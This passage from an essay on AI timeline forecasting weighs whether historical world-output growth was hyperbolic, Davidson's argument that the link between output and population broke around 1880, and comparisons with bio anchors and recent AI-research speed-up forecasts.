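Every date so far rests on two assumptions that critics dispute: that growth accelerated along something like Roodman's curve for most of history, and that whatever drove the acceleration is still at work.

### Whether past growth was hyperbolic

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined the claim that the world economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer made a classic case for this claim in 1993, but Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological series that he believed economists had not analysed, including some that infer population from radiocarbon dates. The best-grounded series were at least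 weakly in tension with the claim.

Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He doubts that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off change explains the evidence at least as well. Before industry, energy came from plants and muscle, nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, and organised research hardly existed. He adds that growth rates in modern countries differ far more than differences in population would explain, and that growth can surge once an obstacle such as bad political institutions is gone. The economist Robin Hanson gave the neatest version of this account in 2000, when he modelled history as a series of exponential periods, each much faster than the last. Garfinkel thought a messier pattern was more likely, with irregular growth in each era below some rough ceiling.

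Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the comments under the post, but he provisionally accepted the criticism of the ancient data. His arithmetic shows how much the case for acceleration depends on the population estimate for the year 0. If world population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody believes that, so growth must have accelerated. But if the population in the year 0 was larger than usually estimated and only doubled by 1500, the same method gives just 100-fold growth over the earlier period. That is quite plausible, so most of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 disappears.

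Christiano then argues from simplicity and the later data. A model with three exponential periods has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but he finds that it fits the years after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel replied that a transition between two eras could last a few hundred years and need not look like one exponential replacing another. Population figures for most of the world are guesswork until 1800, and crops brought from the Americas, such as potatoes and corn, gave population an unusual boost.

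Roodman also commented that he thought Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong value of the scale effect, B. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, B is exactly 1, and an economy ten times larger grows ten times faster. With Roodman's estimate of about 0.55, it grows about three and a half times faster. Any B above zero leads to an explosion, so rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out an explosion.

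In one test that addresses this point, Garfinkel fitted an equation of the same form to population data up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. The range includes zero, so these data do not establish that growth accelerated before 1700, but the range also includes values that lead to an explosion. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data are so unreliable.

Roodman also complained that writers on this subject seldom say what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits any series if the errors can take any shape, so a proper test checks whether the errors are independent. His own model does badly on this test because its errors come in long runs. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all those episodes are in the past.

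Christiano and Garfinkel did not settle which account is better. Christiano preferred the simpler one, while Garfinkel gave at least as much weight to the narratives of economic historians and considered the two accounts comparably plausible. Their disagreement has limited bearing on when TAI will arrive. Christiano did not trust the explosion dates from Roodman's model either, and his own conclusion from historical extrapolation was "maybe, maybe not." If growth came in jumps, the record since 10,000 BCE contains at most two, which is too few to predict when a third would come.

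### The broken link between output and population

Tom Davidson argues that even if growth before 1880 was hyperbolic, the process behind it has stopped. For most of history, the population grew whenever the economy produced more food and housing. More people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output supported still more people. The link between output and population broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year.

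Semi-endogenous growth models, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, can account for both periods. In these models technology comes from research, unlike in Solow's model, but each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last. In the notation that Ord uses,

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and β, which is unrelated to Roodman's B, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The outcome depends on what happens to L:

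| Research labour | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|
| Grows at a fixed rate n | Settles at λn/β |
| Stops growing | Falls towards zero |
| Rises in proportion to A | Proportional to A^(λ−β), so hyperbolic if λ is greater than β |

Steady growth in research labour corresponds to the period since 1880. In these models, the number of researchers must keep rising just to hold growth steady. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for example, research labour must grow at 4 percent a year to keep technology growing at 2 percent. This explains why growth did not quadruple after 1880 even though population did, as a reader pointed out to Davidson. Because the United Nations expects population growth to slow, the models predict slower economic growth this century.

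Assuming that research labour rises with technology simplifies the past, when output was the bottleneck and better technology supported more people, who produced more ideas. The resulting equation has the same form as Roodman's, with λ − β in place of B.

Advanced AI could restore the loop if it can replace people in research and production, because more output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Ord applies this to AI research. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, and research raises that efficiency. Efficiency then grows hyperbolically if λ is greater than β, even with fixed computing power. Ord considers this something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent.

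If Davidson is right, forecasting advanced AI largely means forecasting when the loop will run again. Roodman's model cannot do this, because it extrapolates as if the loop had never stopped. Davidson would trust semi-endogenous models by default, and Roodman's only once something makes output the limit on population again. The 2037 date is therefore close to circular, because the calculation assumes that a condition AI might one day create already held in 2019.

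Davidson notes, however, that Roodman's GWP equation does not include population. The assumption about population comes from the fuller, multi-input model behind the equation, and even that model can produce hyperbolic growth with a fixed population. But this requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with a century in which growth did not accelerate. Anyone defending 2037 on this basis would have to attribute the lack of acceleration to a long run of bad luck or a temporary obstacle.

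The historical value of B also would not show how fast a restored loop would run. It reflects, among other things, how much output it took to support another person and how many ideas that person contributed. With AI, the speed would depend on what it costs to run a system, how easily developers can make it smarter, and whether people are willing to hand over their tasks. AI systems can also be copied. Garfinkel suspects that even the old loop was weaker than this account implies, because his reading on the history of agriculture suggests that Kremer's model overstates the role of innovation in premodern growth.

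### The comparison with bio anchors

Cotra's bio anchors method starts from AI, estimating when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train TAI. To estimate how much computation that would take, Cotra weighted several biological comparisons, including the human brain and all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. How much developers can afford depends on their spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, which lets the same hardware achieve more.

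In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for TAI from about 2050, her 2020 estimate, to about 2040. She also moved the year by which she saw a roughly 15 percent chance of TAI from 2036 to 2030. One important reason was that she had lowered the bar for TAI. She had come to think that automating most machine learning research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to AI that could automate other science.

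Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) attributes most of the error in the original bio anchors forecast to algorithmic progress, citing a 2025 review by John Crox that used newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 successor to bio anchors, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

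Cotra has continued to find her forecasts too slow. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) expected that figure to be more than 100 hours, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Kokotajlo's date of 2037 was 13 years earlier than Cotra's median in 2020 and three years earlier than her median in 2022. The closer match is hardly evidence for the growth model, because only Cotra's estimate had changed. The growth model could also have matched a wide range of dates, since Roodman's four versions of the data put TAI between about 2032 and 2061. If Davidson is right about population, the GWP date contains no information about progress towards AI, so agreement between the two methods would be a coincidence.

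Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy used economics more modestly, to check whether there are strong reasons to reject Cotra's estimates of about a 50 percent chance of TAI by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. A confident forecast of 3 percent growth until 2100 would have been such a reason, but Davidson found no good grounds for that much confidence. Cotra's estimates therefore remain possible, though his finding doesn't confirm them.

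Kokotajlo had ranked bio anchors above the GWP calculation because bio anchors used more relevant information. He later called bio anchors the best starting point for forecasting AI, with everything else as an adjustment. He saw its core as a probability distribution over how much more computation it would take to build TAI with existing ideas. People can disagree about that quantity and revise their views as AI develops, whereas GWP provides almost no information about it.

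His group, the AI Futures Project, now relies mainly on measurements of AI's effect on AI research. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers, to data on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

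The biggest influence on the November forecast was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated other trends, including engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. These simple methods mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

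None of the listed methods uses GWP, but they have their own weaknesses. Much of the evidence comes from one company, and self-reports may exaggerate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The forecast is also about AI's abilities rather than Cotra's growth threshold.

### Whether transformative AI would be unprecedented

*How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* defends the growth model only as a rebuttal to people who give transformative AI a low prior probability, before considering evidence about AI itself. Davidson's report cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. Davidson takes their answers to imply far less than a 1 percent chance of growth above 30 percent. But the survey showed them growth rates only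 for the twentieth century.

A longer record makes such confidence harder to defend. According to the usual estimates, GWP growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Another tenfold increase would be the third. Garfinkel's criticism of the ancient data casts doubt on the first increase and on any smooth trend connecting the two, but he accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, which leaves at least one precedent.

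Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought that if history consisted of separate growth modes, his argument against a low prior would be somewhat weaker but still sufficient, since a much faster mode has appeared before. Hanson's extrapolation from earlier jumps suggests a new mode within a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or less. Karnofsky admits there is no very strong reason to expect the jumps to follow a pattern.

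The prior that the record supports depends on the unit of time. Two tenfold increases in 12,000 years suggest a chance of about 2 percent in any one century. Christiano thinks the time between accelerations depends on how fast the economy is growing, so he would count doublings of output instead of years. Roodman's series contains about 15 doublings, and at 3.5 percent growth another five would take a century. Two increases in 15 doublings suggest nearly even odds of another within a century. This second calculation is a rough illustration, not Christiano's own, and both figures rest on two events, one of them doubtful. Still, a sceptic who counts in years can accept the whole historical record and start from a low probability.

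Davidson's population argument is a more serious problem for the rebuttal. If growth accelerated in the past because more output led to more people, and more output no longer has that effect, a sceptic can reasonably treat the steady growth since 1880 as the relevant precedent. AI might restore the feedback loop, but only if it can do most of the work that people do, and the sceptic may doubt that anyone will build such AI soon. Past growth is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the world economy could never accelerate again, but it gives no reason to expect such AI in this decade rather than the next century.

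This use of the model doesn't require a date, so it still works even though the model's predicted explosion dates are slipping. It also still works if AI becomes important before GDP accelerates.

### Growth models that begin with AI

Most growth arguments from 2025 and 2026, like Ord's, begin with AI replacing labour and research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. Earlier papers assumed that AI research was fully automated and examined whether progress would then feed on itself. The newer model derives the conditions for an intelligence explosion from the speed of automation, which researchers can already observe, and estimates that speed from data on the length of tasks AI can complete. It addresses when the feedback loop might start again, which Davidson said Roodman's model could not answer.

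A common objection from economics is that a few tasks AI cannot do may hold back everything else. Suppose a research project needs all its steps, and AI completes 90 percent of the work instantly. The other 10 percent still takes as long as before, so the project goes at most ten times faster. If AI does half the work, the project goes only twice as fast. Davidson considers this and several other objections in his report and finds some of them partly convincing, but he still thinks explosive growth by 2100 is plausible. Much depends on which tasks AI cannot do and for how long, and neither can be inferred from past GWP.
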